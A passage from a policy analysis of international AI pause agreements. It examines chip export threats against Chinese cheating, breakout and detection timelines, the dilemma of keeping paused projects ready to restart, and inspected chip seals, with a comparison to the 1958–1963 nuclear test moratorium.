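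Wagman's pact would do little to reduce the exploitation loss if a cheat succeeded. It could also encourage racing at first, since each country would want to be ahead when they had to stop. A country that expected to stop in month 14 would have a strong reason to get as far as possible by month 13. The pact would be safer if it treated a sudden speed-up as a warning sign.

### Making cheating expensive

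Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) wrote *How to Make an AI Deal With China* in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to make China want a mutual deal.

The obvious penalty for cheating is to restrict China's supply of foreign AI chips. Suppose a secret Chinese project needs 1.2 million chip-months, where a chip-month is one chip running for a month. China has 100,000 suitable chips and buys another 10,000 each month. If sales continue, the project takes about 8.4 months. If the United States had stopped sales before the project began, it would take 12. But if the United States discovers the project after four months and stops sales then, the project takes about 9.1 months,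 a delay of only about three weeks, because the chips China already owns keep working.

The threat is therefore much more useful for persuading China to sign and comply than for stopping a violation in progress. The United States could cut off rented computing power abroad much faster, but a government planning to cheat would avoid depending on it.

The threat also works only if China wants what the United States might withhold, but China has ordered few of the chips that Washington allowed it to buy. Cutting trade more broadly would hurt China more, but China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports again. Fear of trade disruption was already changing American policy, according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025).

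A threat must also depend on what the other side does. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the United States faces a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. Neither policy would necessarily help with an AI agreement. If the United States trades chips for farm purchases, it may be unwilling to cut off the chips over AI. If it withholds chips whatever China does, China gains nothing by complying. Goldstein and Salib's plan needs controls that the United States would relax if China complied and tighten if it cheated.

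Chinese leaders could also see the plan as part of the race. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest and argues that existential risks cannot become bargaining chips. A threat to cut off China's supply of AI chips would seem to confirm the Chinese warning. The threat might cause less alarm if the United States had already slowed its own laboratories in a way China could check, because China could then see that the deal would bind both countries.

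The threat would not reduce the harm to the United States if China cheated successfully. It also protects only the United States, since China has no comparable control over American chips. China might therefore ask for something in return, such as a chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American technological lead. Few American politicians would agree to give up that lead, but a deal that kept China behind would give it a strong reason to cheat.

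### Keeping a paused project ready to restart

All these plans are safer for a state that can catch up quickly, so a cautious government may want to keep a paused project ready to restart. But this would also let it pull ahead faster if it decided to cheat.

Suppose again that breakout takes 12 months, detection 4 and catching up 6. A state that keeps a project ready can catch up in 2 months, but it could also break out in 7. The table shows how many spare months a state would have if its rival cheated.

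| | The rival has no project ready | The rival has a project ready |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no project ready | 2 months to spare | 3 months too late |
| The state has a project ready | 6 months to spare | 1 month to spare |

Each state is safer with a project ready, whatever the other does. But if both keep one ready, each has only one month to spare, instead of the two it would have if neither did. If governments cared only about this margin, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if both were honest and wanted the agreement to last.

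The result depends on the numbers. If readiness cut breakout time only to nine months, both states would have three months to spare and would be safer than if neither had prepared. Two governments could therefore allow preparations that help a state catch up more than they help it break out. There may be few of these, since both tasks need the same researchers and chips.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they paused nuclear testing in 1958. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to start again, announced its decision at the end of August 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about ten weeks. The United States began testing underground in September but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. When the two countries banned atmospheric tests in 1963, American military chiefs insisted on staying ready to resume them. The ban survived, but it was an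 easier case than AI because atmospheric tests were hard to hide and a few months' lead in testing did not let either country dominate the other.

AI projects would be less threatening if rivals could see them restart. Each government could store its reserved chips under seals that the other's inspectors checked constantly. If inspectors noticed a broken seal within two weeks and a prepared government needed two months to catch up, that government could catch up within two and a half months of the seal being broken. If a breakout took seven months, it would have four and a half months to spare instead of one.

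A clever cheat would leave the seals alone and secretly move its researchers and plans to another site. Detection might then take four months again. A government can copy plans in seconds, but it needs chips to use them. If inspectors have counted the chips, a second project has to find others, which takes time and leaves traces. A state that wants to stay ready without frightening its rival should therefore keep its chips where the rival can count them, even though this also makes them easier to attack.
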